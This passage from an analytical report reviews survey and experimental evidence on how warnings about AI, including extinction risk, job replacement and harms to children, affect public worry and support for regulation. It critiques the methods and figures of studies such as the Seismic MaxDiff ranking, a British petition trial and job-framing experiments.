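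The Existential Risk Observatory also reported the share of people whose awareness increased, but this number is less trustworthy than the averages. It asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction, and counted their awareness as increased if they added AI or moved it up the list. On average, 40% did so. But it treated people who moved AI down the list the same as those who didn't change their answer, so random changes in people's answers would have produced many apparent increases in awareness.

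Neither round can show an effect on support for regulation. The Existential Risk Observatory found that people who had become more aware of the risk widely endorsed a government role in regulating AI, but many of them may have endorsed it before they saw the messages.

In the second round, a *Time* article by Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points, while another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. Each article had 50 readers, so the difference may be partly chance, though Hewitt and colleagues found similar variation among campaign ads.

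At Harvard, newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, so the event may have led some supporters to support the idea more strongly, a change that a yes/no question would not have shown.

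### When people lowered their estimates

Warnings about AI don't always make people more worried. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Katja Grace, September 2024), the research group AI Impacts showed about 570 Americans short arguments that AI might cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, and asked them to estimate the probability of such an outcome before and after. In the first round, far more people lowered their estimate than raised it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling.

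The counterarguments listed under each argument probably lowered the estimates. Among people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments for half an hour, but 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered theirs. The results may differ because Soares was there to answer the counterarguments, which went unanswered in the poll, though his audience was also much friendlier.

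Even without counterarguments, the effect in the main round of 500 people was small. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. If the arguments had no effect and people's answers changed only at random, a split at least as uneven as 100 people raising their estimate and 75 lowering it would occur about 6% of the time.

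Some people changed their answers for no good reason. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, and Grace suspects that they couldn't find their old number again. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The poll also included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, but it was among the three worst at raising estimates.

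The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, performed worst. It may have reassured participants, because the version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* says the typical expert puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at between 0.4% and 5%, far below the average participant's 24%. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that other people may resist warnings of this kind because they don't accept that AI belongs in the same category as nuclear war.

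### The rival-species argument

One of the arguments did describe AI as a rival species. AI Impacts calls it the "second species argument", and the published version, which may differ slightly from the one in the poll, has four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because we are better at thinking and at coordinating with one another.
2. If another "species" appears that is better at these things than we are, it will come to dominate us in the same way.
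3. AI "will essentially be a 'species' with superior abilities to humans".
4. "Therefore AI will dominate humans."

A longer version, in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, comes closer to describing AI as humanity's successor. In this version, AI "will replace humans" as the most cognitively able species, and the future loses most of its value.

The second species argument ranked somewhere between fourth and sixth of eleven in how much it raised estimates, in a group with two other arguments about AI systems taking over. The three arguments that raised estimates more were about people using AI to bring about futures that others would find catastrophic, AI helping to create other dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. All eleven arguments scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling people found them.

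Under the definitions used here, this is a generic risk message because it describes AI taking over without anyone wanting it to. Its middling result suggests that the idea of a successor species is not especially persuasive, but the evidence is weak because only about 45 people can have read each argument.

Campaigners may find more encouragement in the argument about people using AI to get the future they want, which was among the top three. As in the successionist message, the danger comes from human wishes, but there is no accusation against AI companies or anyone else in particular, and no mention of replacing humanity. Still, if blaming the danger on what some people want put audiences off, we would expect this argument to have done worse.

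### How far these results still apply

Apart from the Harvard event, nearly all of these measurements of extinction warnings date from between 2022 and early 2025, and public awareness of the risk has grown since. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7% mentioned AI. The figure rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026 (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). The samples are small and the group warns against taking the 34% too literally, but the upward trend is clear enough.

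Awareness of the risk may still not produce majority support for rules aimed at it. When awareness was at 24%, the Observatory wrote in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that a majority was unlikely to support regulation aimed specifically at extinction, as opposed to job loss.

Nobody knows whether a warning about extinction is more or less effective now than it was in early 2024. It may be less effective because more people have already heard it, and at Harvard the people who knew most about the topic changed their views least. Or it may be more effective because news since then has made it sound less like science fiction. If familiarity weakens the ordinary warning, the successionist message could have an advantage just because it is new to most people. A test run this year would have to separate the effect of that novelty from any lasting effect of the accusation.

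## Jobs, children, inequality and extinction ranked against each other

A warning about extinction can worry people more than no warning, but a campaign has to decide what to mention first, and jobs or children might be a better choice. Researchers have compared these themes by asking people to rank messages and, less often, by showing different messages to different people. Extinction came last in both of the main comparisons. Neither included the accusation that AI's builders want to replace humanity, so they mostly show how the losses in a successionist message compare with one another.

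### The Seismic ranking

The most detailed ranking is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The writers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. Seismic's team presumably knows how to write a message, but it also has a strategy to promote.

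The survey covered 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025, recruited online through five panel providers. Answers were weighted by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions in the usual MaxDiff format, picking the best and worst of four messages drawn at random. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times.

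The researchers kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactic. Some stated a risk, for example, while others appealed to consensus or told a story.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, with the least variation in scores | Women; people aged 65 and over with adult children |
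| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

Even people without children ranked the children theme second. In both the jobs and children themes, messages that plainly stated a risk did better than stories or appeals to what other people think.

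Most groups ranked existential risk worst or second-worst of the six themes, and the youngest adults put it fourth. The paper's abstract describes a more uniform result, calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, *From catastrophic to concrete*, repeats the phrase.

Trippenbach and colleagues also say that jobs and children outperformed the more abstract themes in every group, yet they report that people aged 25 to 34 responded "most strongly to Inequality messages". This contradicts the claim about every group if people of that age ranked inequality first, but it may only mean that they responded to those messages more strongly than other age groups did.

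None of the six themes was about what AI's builders want. Even if a message about jobs or extinction used the word "replace", an average over three messages could not show the effect of that word.

### What last place shows

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their data support a narrower conclusion, that three sentences about existential risk did worse than fifteen sentences about other things.

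The survey had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether any of the messages worked. Suppose the jobs messages raised support for regulation by 10 points, the children messages by 9 and the existential messages by 6. People might rank them in that order, but they might also do so if the effects were 1, 0 and −2 points. A campaigner would want to use the existential messages in the first case and drop them in the second.

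Controlled experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger suggest that warnings about existential risk have some effect. These warnings can still rank low, because a message can work and be less popular than another.

It is also unclear whether people were choosing the messages most likely to make them act or the ones they found most convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to find the messages that would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But when they explain the method, they say people picked the most and least "compelling" message. Someone might find a sentence about unemployment compelling because they already agree with it, yet have no intention of signing anything. If the question was about action, people were predicting their own behavior. Either way, O'Keefe found that people are poor judges of which message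 will persuade, which is a reason not to rely much on these answers.

The small number of messages is a further problem, because a single one can change a theme's rank. One of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. The other two averaged zero, so without that message the theme would have ranked above inequality.

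More generally, if *s* is the standard deviation of the scores of different sentences on the same theme, then:

standard error of the difference between two theme averages = *s* × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.8*s*

The measured gap between two equally good themes would therefore typically be more than half as large as the gap between two sentences on a single theme. Surveying more people would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of sentences. Trippenbach and colleagues say that theme mattered more than tactic, and they may be right, but they also list the small number of messages as a limitation.

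The researchers have a good argument for using MaxDiff. When people rate messages one at a time, many give everything a high score, and some people score more generously than others. Choosing between messages avoids both problems and is easier than putting 18 of them in order. The researchers add that it resembles real life, where people have to set priorities. This makes MaxDiff a reasonable way to find out which subject gets people's attention, but they are wrong to also call it a reliable measure of "message effectiveness".

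The ranking is therefore decent evidence that in October 2025 most Americans would have been more willing to listen to a warning about jobs or children than to one about extinction. That may have changed somewhat, because more Americans now name AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The ranking may also have depended on what was in the news. Some participants in Seismic's focus groups brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides after conversations with chatbots had been widely reported.

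### The case for everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues also have a reason besides the ranking for emphasising everyday harms. They observe that most people already favour strong rules for AI but don't consider the issue important. They argue that lobbyists and officials decide issues that few voters care about, so campaigners need to make voters care more about AI. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57% of people were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Campaigners could therefore link AI to problems that people already care about.

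They give three psychological reasons why extinction is a hard subject for the public:

- People avoid reminders of their own death and may dismiss a message that contains one.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic to them.
- They remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they are inferring these effects from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence about AI. They single out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a message that most people are likely to dismiss. The Harvard event is a partial counterexample to the first effect. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience that heard one of the book's authors argue for that message, and its median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend, though,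 and people who avoid thinking about death would probably have stayed at home.

They count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a campaign success, which is harder for them to explain. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many could remember the Second World War. This is plausible, but it means a message about mass death can work if people can picture the deaths.

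The researchers also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of deaths, and searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably for the first time in August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news. This suggests that a concrete tragedy can make people curious about regulation. But people search for what is in the news, and the researchers say that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

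Many campaigners worry about extinction far more than about chatbots, so they need to know whether anger over everyday harms would lead to the rules they want. Trippenbach and colleagues think it could. A law passed because of teenage suicides might require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and these would also apply to more dangerous systems. They acknowledge that the law might require only parental controls or an age limit. Such a law would do little about the risks that worry these campaigners most.

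### What people said about their jobs

Jobs rank high, but participants in Seismic's focus groups rarely connected political action with the threat to their own job. They cared a lot about their work but often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position.

This is a problem for a ranking meant to find the messages most likely to make people act. People may have picked the jobs messages because they found them compelling, without intending to act. Or the messages may have supplied the missing connection by presenting job losses as a public problem. The focus groups and the ranking used different people and methods, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

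Telling people that AI's builders want to replace them might lead them to see job loss as a political problem rather than a personal one. A worker who thinks she'll lose her job because she hasn't kept up may sign up for a course, but she has a reason to call her representative if she thinks someone is deliberately building a machine to take it. This is only a hypothesis, but it would be worth testing because it predicts that the message would increase action more than it increases worry.

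The participants' complaints were partly about dignity. They often talked about respect and replaceability, which Trippenbach and colleagues take as a sign that people fear losing their value as well as their wages. Some also blamed the people building AI without being shown a campaign that did so. A participant from Illinois accused "the tech bros" of greed, saying they see only dollar signs and want to "make everything AI". The message "they want to replace you to save money" would fit what this participant already believes, whereas a message about machines inheriting the Earth would require believing in a different motive.

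The groups that Seismic recommends targeting have similar concerns. The researchers sorted respondents to the five-country survey into 20 clusters by attitude, and the paper concentrates on two that seemed both worried and willing to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" were twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians" were less worried about their own work, but about half worried about AI replacing human relationships, and 60% thought there was too little regulation. Both groups sound receptive to talk of replacement, though they probably have different kinds of replacement in mind. But the clusters come from the June survey, so they don't show how these people would react to any particular message.

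### A British trial with a petition

A better design would give each person only one harm to read about and then see what they do. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, planned such experiments in Britain and the United States in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Each experiment would have eight groups and compare harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The researchers wanted to measure both people's intentions and actions such as signing a petition.

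*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports results from the British trial, a preregistered randomised experiment with 3,467 adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

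Random assignment makes the British trial stronger evidence than the Seismic ranking. Extinction came last in both, and the result is more credible because the two studies used different methods in different countries. The order of the other themes is less stable. Environmental harms were far ahead in Britain but were not among the six themes in the Seismic study. Jobs came first in the American ranking but scored little more than half as much as the environment in the British trial.

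The size of these gaps is hard to interpret. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the best theme to 100 and scaled the others relative to it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and extinction could still have had a useful effect. The figure for petition signatures covers all participants, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign. If the trial kept the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people. When about a quarter of people sign, groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of around 8 percentage points, so smaller differences between themes would be uncertain.

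The post is also second-hand, and it seems either to misreport at least one other result or to describe a different measure. It says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same Seismic research, say it held steady at around 60%.

The entrepreneur also compares a London protest about extinction, which drew about 300 people, with a Pennsylvania petition against a data centre, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak support for the trial's result because signing a petition takes much less effort than protesting.

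An online experiment by Brodeur provides better evidence for the environmental theme. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidising AI. It made little difference whether the messages came from a scientist or a journalist.

Even when researchers ask only about worries, the ranking depends on which ones they include, and a theme can come first because a stronger one was left out. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking compared 16 concerns about AI, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Most of the others were close together, so their exact order means little. None of the top three was a theme in the Seismic study. Clearer Thinking had only 403 participants, and its list omitted the environmental effects of data centres, the kind of harm that came first in Britain.

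### Blue Rose Research and support for Democrats

In the United States, Blue Rose Research has tested political videos on a much larger scale. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* combines polls of 2,700 to 8,600 people each, from December 2025 to March 2026, with experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos. The experiments ran from January 2025 to March 2026. The firm grouped the videos by topic and measured how much each one increased support for Democrats. It reports that "AI-specific populism" increased support more than other topics did.

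One script included in the report as an example claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and accuses "mega-corporations" of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then offers a guaranteed new job, income protection of up to $250,000, free healthcare premiums and protection from losing one's home, with corporations and billionaires paying for it. The line "They work for the bots. We work for you" appears near the end.

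That line is close to a successionist message, since it accuses powerful people of siding with machines against humans. But the motive in the rest of the script is profit, and nobody in it wants machines to replace humanity. Viewers also heard an offer of a guaranteed job and a secure home. If the video won votes, that offer may well have mattered more than the accusation. Testing the accusation's effect would require a second version of the video that leaves it out.

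These experiments measure persuasion better than a MaxDiff does, because they estimate how much a video changes people's views. But they measure changes in support for the Democrats, not for AI regulation. A voter can move towards the Democrats because the party promises to protect his income, and still not care about safety tests for AI. Blue Rose Research itself argues that conversations about "policy specifics, timelines, regulation" miss what voters care about. It also didn't compare job losses with extinction or harm to children, so its result doesn't show which warning about AI works best.

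*Polling as Propaganda*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), attacks the report as a Democratic messaging document and calls its approach "anti-technology, anti-business, populist propaganda". ITIF, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, argues that higher productivity raises living standards even though some jobs disappear, and that governments should focus on helping displaced workers find new jobs.

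Some of ITIF's criticisms are good. It says the 75% figure has no credible basis, and the script doesn't give a source for it. If the video persuades people partly through a false claim, an honest campaign can't expect the same result. ITIF also objects to a question that made people choose between helping workers at the expense of tech profits and letting tech companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". On that question, 58% chose the workers and 20% the companies. Many people would presumably like both new technology and help for workers, and the AI Policy Institute's poll showed how much support can change with the alternative offered.

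Other criticisms are weaker. For example, ITIF says the pollsters primed people by describing the economy as rigged, but that description appears in the commentary in their report. The pollsters asked people to choose between "rigged for the elite" and "mostly fair for everyone".

ITIF also accuses the firm of burying the finding that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. That finding is on the same slide as the one ITIF says the firm emphasised, that 69% expect AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful. ITIF doesn't mention another question on the slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, which only 18% answered optimistically and 39% pessimistically. Quoting just one of the two optimism questions could make the public look either evenly divided or more pessimistic than optimistic.

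ITIF missed a stranger result in the report. 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason. The first worry is a special case of the second, so it shouldn't be more common. Mentioning AI apparently made people more worried about job loss. Campaigners therefore have a reason to mention AI, though polls that mention it need careful interpretation.

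In January 2026 AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. Candidates in the 2026 midterms therefore had a reason to connect it with better-known problems. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for campaigns, points to AI's links with prices and unemployment and cites polls showing public demand for action. Such polls do not test messages, and nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of midterm advertisements about AI.

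### Where a successionist message might rank

How well a successionist message ranks would probably depend on what people think they would lose. If they take "They want to replace you" to be about work, it should do well in the United States, where the jobs theme was strong. If they think of a chatbot taking a parent's place, it might do as well as the messages about children, although the British result for relationships in general was only modest. If they think of machines replacing the human species, it would rely on the theme that came last in both countries. The campaign page that refers to "your job" and "humankind" combines the best and worst American themes. Because the ranking tested themes separately, it can't show whether mentioning jobs would help the extinction message or mentioning extinction would make the jobs message less believable.

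Accusing AI's builders of wanting to replace people might also change the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction does badly because it is abstract and distant. A message about particular people who want something now is less abstract, but people may find a wish to replace humanity harder to believe than greed, because it is an unusual motive. *UK Compass* tested five policy messages with dials and reports that the strongest ones named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. Blame was therefore only part of what those messages had in common.

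The rankings suggest that campaigners should compare the successionist message with more than a generic warning about extinction. Suppose that warning raises support for regulation by 3 points alone and by 5 points when the accusation is added. The accusation has added 2 points, but if a plain warning about jobs raises support by 6, the campaign would do better to use that. Adding the accusation to the jobs warning might increase the gain, or it might reduce it because people stop believing the message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children and leaving future ones until last, so a campaign that follows this advice would also need to test where in the script the accusation belongs.

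## Messages about being replaced at work

Many people who read "They want to replace you" will think first of their jobs. In experiments, warnings that AI will take jobs have made people somewhat more worried and more eager for politicians to act. The warnings have increased support for particular policies much less, and researchers have rarely asked about the limits on advanced AI that campaigners against superhuman AI want.

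### When the jobs will go

Campaigners might try to make a job warning more alarming by bringing the date closer. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024, as described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

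People who read the closer dates expected automation only somewhat sooner, if at all, and were no more worried than people who read the 2060 forecast. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly above the control group's level, perhaps because people found it easier to believe. The university's news story states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the article's abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), is the safer source and reports no general increase.

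Taken together, the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology. They did not change support for limiting automation, retraining workers or a universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.

Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn" because people barely changed their expectations or policy views even after reading that human-level AI might be only a few years away. The reason is less clear. Some people may have disbelieved the forecast, while others may have believed it but doubted that the policies would help. The researchers say they did not test how credible people found the experts. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, so the study could easily miss a difference of less than 8 percentage points on a yes/no question between groups given different dates.

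### "Your income" or "economies everywhere"

The successionist message uses "you" on the assumption that people care most about threats to themselves. An experiment by Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd casts doubt on that assumption. They compared a story about AI's effects on "your income" with one about its effects on "economies everywhere". Readers found the issue more personally relevant when the story was about economies, according to the University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing*.

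In the University of Florida's *How Non-Experts Share Information About Technology Risks*, people who found the issue more relevant also saw greater economic risks, and those who saw greater risks were more willing to share the story. The paper suggests that people share such stories to warn others. But the researchers randomized only the wording, so these links are correlations. The results also concern sharing rather than support for regulation, and they were published in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when few people had seen a machine do anything like their own work.

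The wording may matter because readers can check "your income" against their own lives. A plumber might reasonably decide that AI won't take her job but still accept that it could damage the economy. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found that a majority of people surveyed in the United States and Germany saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Research-based information about automation's likely effects then reduced respondents' concerns. Beliefs about automation can therefore change, though a campaign would be trying to increase concern.

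### Replaced by a robot or by a person

People also react differently to replacement depending on whose job it is. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni asked people to imagine a firm replacing its employees with either new staff or robots (*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, 2019). When participants imagined watching from outside, 67% preferred the firm to hire human replacements, compared with only 40% when they imagined losing their own job (Reynolds, *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, 2019).

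People seem to be less upset when a machine replaces them because they compare themselves with other people more than with machines, so their self-worth suffers less. They regarded robots as the bigger threat to their economic future, but Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) reports that the feelings about self-worth were stronger. The work included 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) adds that people who had recently lost their jobs reacted similarly.

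A warning that a machine will take your job may therefore hurt your pride less than campaigners expect, and you may be angrier to hear that it will take someone else's. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, thought this might lead employee representatives to respond less strongly to automation than to outsourcing.

This doesn't show that people accept being replaced by robots, because someone lost a job in both options. The scenarios also didn't include anyone who wanted machines to take over. A successionist message relies on workers feeling insulted, and a worker might feel very insulted by a billionaire who considers her obsolete even if she doesn't feel insulted by a robot. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication since chatbots became common, so the percentages may have changed now that machines can hold a conversation.

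### How to state the losses

The way a message describes job losses can matter even when the total stays the same. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, ran seven experiments in China, each with 260 to 322 people. The basic text was an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group also read a list of the industries that would lose jobs, such as logistics and sales, and another read the list with a percentage for each industry.

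The percentages made AI seem less threatening in all seven experiments. In the second, the average rating of AI's threat on a seven-point scale was 4.27 with the percentages and 4.86 without them. In the fourth, Wu and colleagues gave the percentage group a slightly worse forecast (59% instead of 58%), but that group still rated AI as less threatening (4.19 compared with 4.65) and thought mass job losses were less likely.

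Wu and colleagues think that readers add up the industries in a plain list, treating each as further evidence, but average the percentages, which gives a lower figure. Confusion could also explain the result. In the machine-translated English version of the third experiment, services account for 28% of the replaced jobs and all other industries for 30%, although these shares should add up to 100%. If the original Chinese has the same problem, some readers may have trusted the forecast less.

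Campaigners should probably leave out the percentages, but they have less reason to add a list of industries. In the first experiment, a third group read only the 58% total, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the plain-list group.

The sixth experiment came closest to measuring views on policy. Support for AI research, including public funding for it, averaged 4.68 out of 7 among people who read the plain list and 5.25 among those who read the percentages. The experiment had no control group, so this gap can't show whether a warning about jobs reduces support for research. Someone can also be unenthusiastic about paying for AI research without wanting to restrict it.

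In the last experiment, people advised an imaginary friend or relative who was looking for work. Those who had read the plain list were less willing to recommend jobs that AI could easily do.

### Protecting workers and restricting AI

People who fear for their jobs might support two kinds of policy. Retraining, unemployment benefits and UBI protect workers without stopping companies from building more powerful AI. Mandatory safety tests and bans on superhuman AI restrict the systems themselves. Taxes on robots and limits on automation fall in between, because they make it harder to replace workers but don't necessarily limit how capable AI can become. A campaign for a ban gains little if its message only makes people want better unemployment benefits.

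People don't support all policies that protect workers equally. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, of whom 52% would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% in one with guaranteed income. Someone alarmed by a warning about jobs may therefore still reject UBI, one of the policies Menon and Zhang asked about.

In the largest experiment on job-loss messages, which tested several policies, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The experiment is reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper from the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin.

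The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one combined the two. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read a campaign message.

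| Change compared with no statement, in percentage points | Pessimistic | Balanced | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Gave job losses as a reason | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Willing to sign a petition | No significant change | −3.5 | −3.0 |

In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, so an increase of 6.7 points is substantial. It is also considerably larger than the average effect on vote choice in Hewitt and colleagues' archive of campaign ads. But "intervene" can mean almost anything, and the statement combined a warning with a promise to protect workers, so the promise may have produced some of the increase.

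Battiston and colleagues then let people choose any number of nine policies. One group, which they called constraints on big tech, combined stronger rules for AI and social media with breaking up technology monopolies. Support for it rose slightly, and by a similar amount, after each of the three statements, so the pessimistic statement had no clear advantage over a cheerful promise of new jobs. Perhaps reading any politician's statement about AI makes people think the government should do something.

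The robot tax was an exception. People who read the pessimistic statement were significantly more likely to support taxing firms that use robots than people who read the optimistic one, so the warning probably did influence support for a policy that discourages replacing workers. None of the nine policies would have limited how powerful AI can become, so the study can't show whether a warning about jobs helps a campaign for such a limit.

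In the paper subtitled *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, so the subtitle might unduly worry campaigners who warn about jobs. Overall, almost 43% of people said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did so online, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements.

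The statements also had no measurable effect on policy views about two months later, when 2,991 people answered a follow-up survey. With roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up was barely large enough to detect an effect of the original 6.7 points, so a smaller effect may have remained. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government in the meantime may also have changed people's views.

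Battiston and colleagues report that the rise in concern about job losses came mostly from people who were optimistic about AI and jobs at the start of the survey. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Only about 11% of people gave optimistic answers beforehand, so concern among them would have had to rise by more than 55 points to produce more than half of the overall 12.1-point increase. A safer conclusion is only that the statement affected optimists more than other people.

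The statements did not significantly increase how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Like the Florida experiment, this suggests people can support action because they are worried about workers in general. A more personal demonstration might have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI doing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation, presumably increasing it, but did not affect support for ordinary redistribution.

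That is the best sign so far that a threat to someone's own job can increase support for restricting the technology. But Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, found nearly the opposite in July 2023. After using generative AI for the study, British adults did not feel that their jobs were at greater risk and became more positive about the technology, though they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. We can't yet assume that people will want tighter rules for AI just because they have seen what it can do.

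Battiston and colleagues also cite earlier work by Borwein and others, in which technological change did less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers. If that is because people can blame someone for offshoring but see automation as nobody's decision, telling them that AI's builders want to replace them might close some of the gap.

### Public concern since the experiments

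By October 2026, 84% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to workers. Two years earlier, 66% of Battiston and colleagues' control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The two groups were in different countries and answered different questions, so the 18-point gap does not measure how much concern has grown. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a June 2026 poll in which 73% of working-class American voters were worried that AI would lead to job losses.

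Still, concern was probably lower during all of these experiments than it is now. A message that only says AI threatens workers has few people left to convince, but support for particular restrictions may have more room to grow.

People worry less about their own jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. Among people who didn't use AI at work, 53% put it below 5%. So most voters can see AI as a threat to workers while many of them feel fairly safe themselves, much as Arntz and colleagues found before ChatGPT.

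Workers who did use AI gave an average of 25%, and those who used it for more hours were more afraid, even within the same broad occupation. Hartley and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on layoffs or job ads, so they think people learn to fear the technology by watching it do their work. These workers might take "They want to replace you" more personally than most people would have in 2022, and might find a forecast of job losses within two years easier to believe than Menon and Zhang's participants did in March 2024.

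An experiment registered for June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, could provide newer evidence. The researchers planned to assign people to different videos and information about capital, and to measure support for redistribution separately from support for AI-specific regulation. They do not appear to have published results yet.

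## Messages about humanity being replaced

Unlike a warning about jobs, the claim that Big Tech is "building AI to replace humankind" threatens people as human beings rather than as workers. Psychologists have tested how people react when machines seem to threaten humanity, mostly by showing them videos of robots. The videos often made people feel more threatened, but such threats have changed policy views less reliably. Participants in these experiments were never told that anyone wanted humanity replaced.

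### Realistic and identity threats

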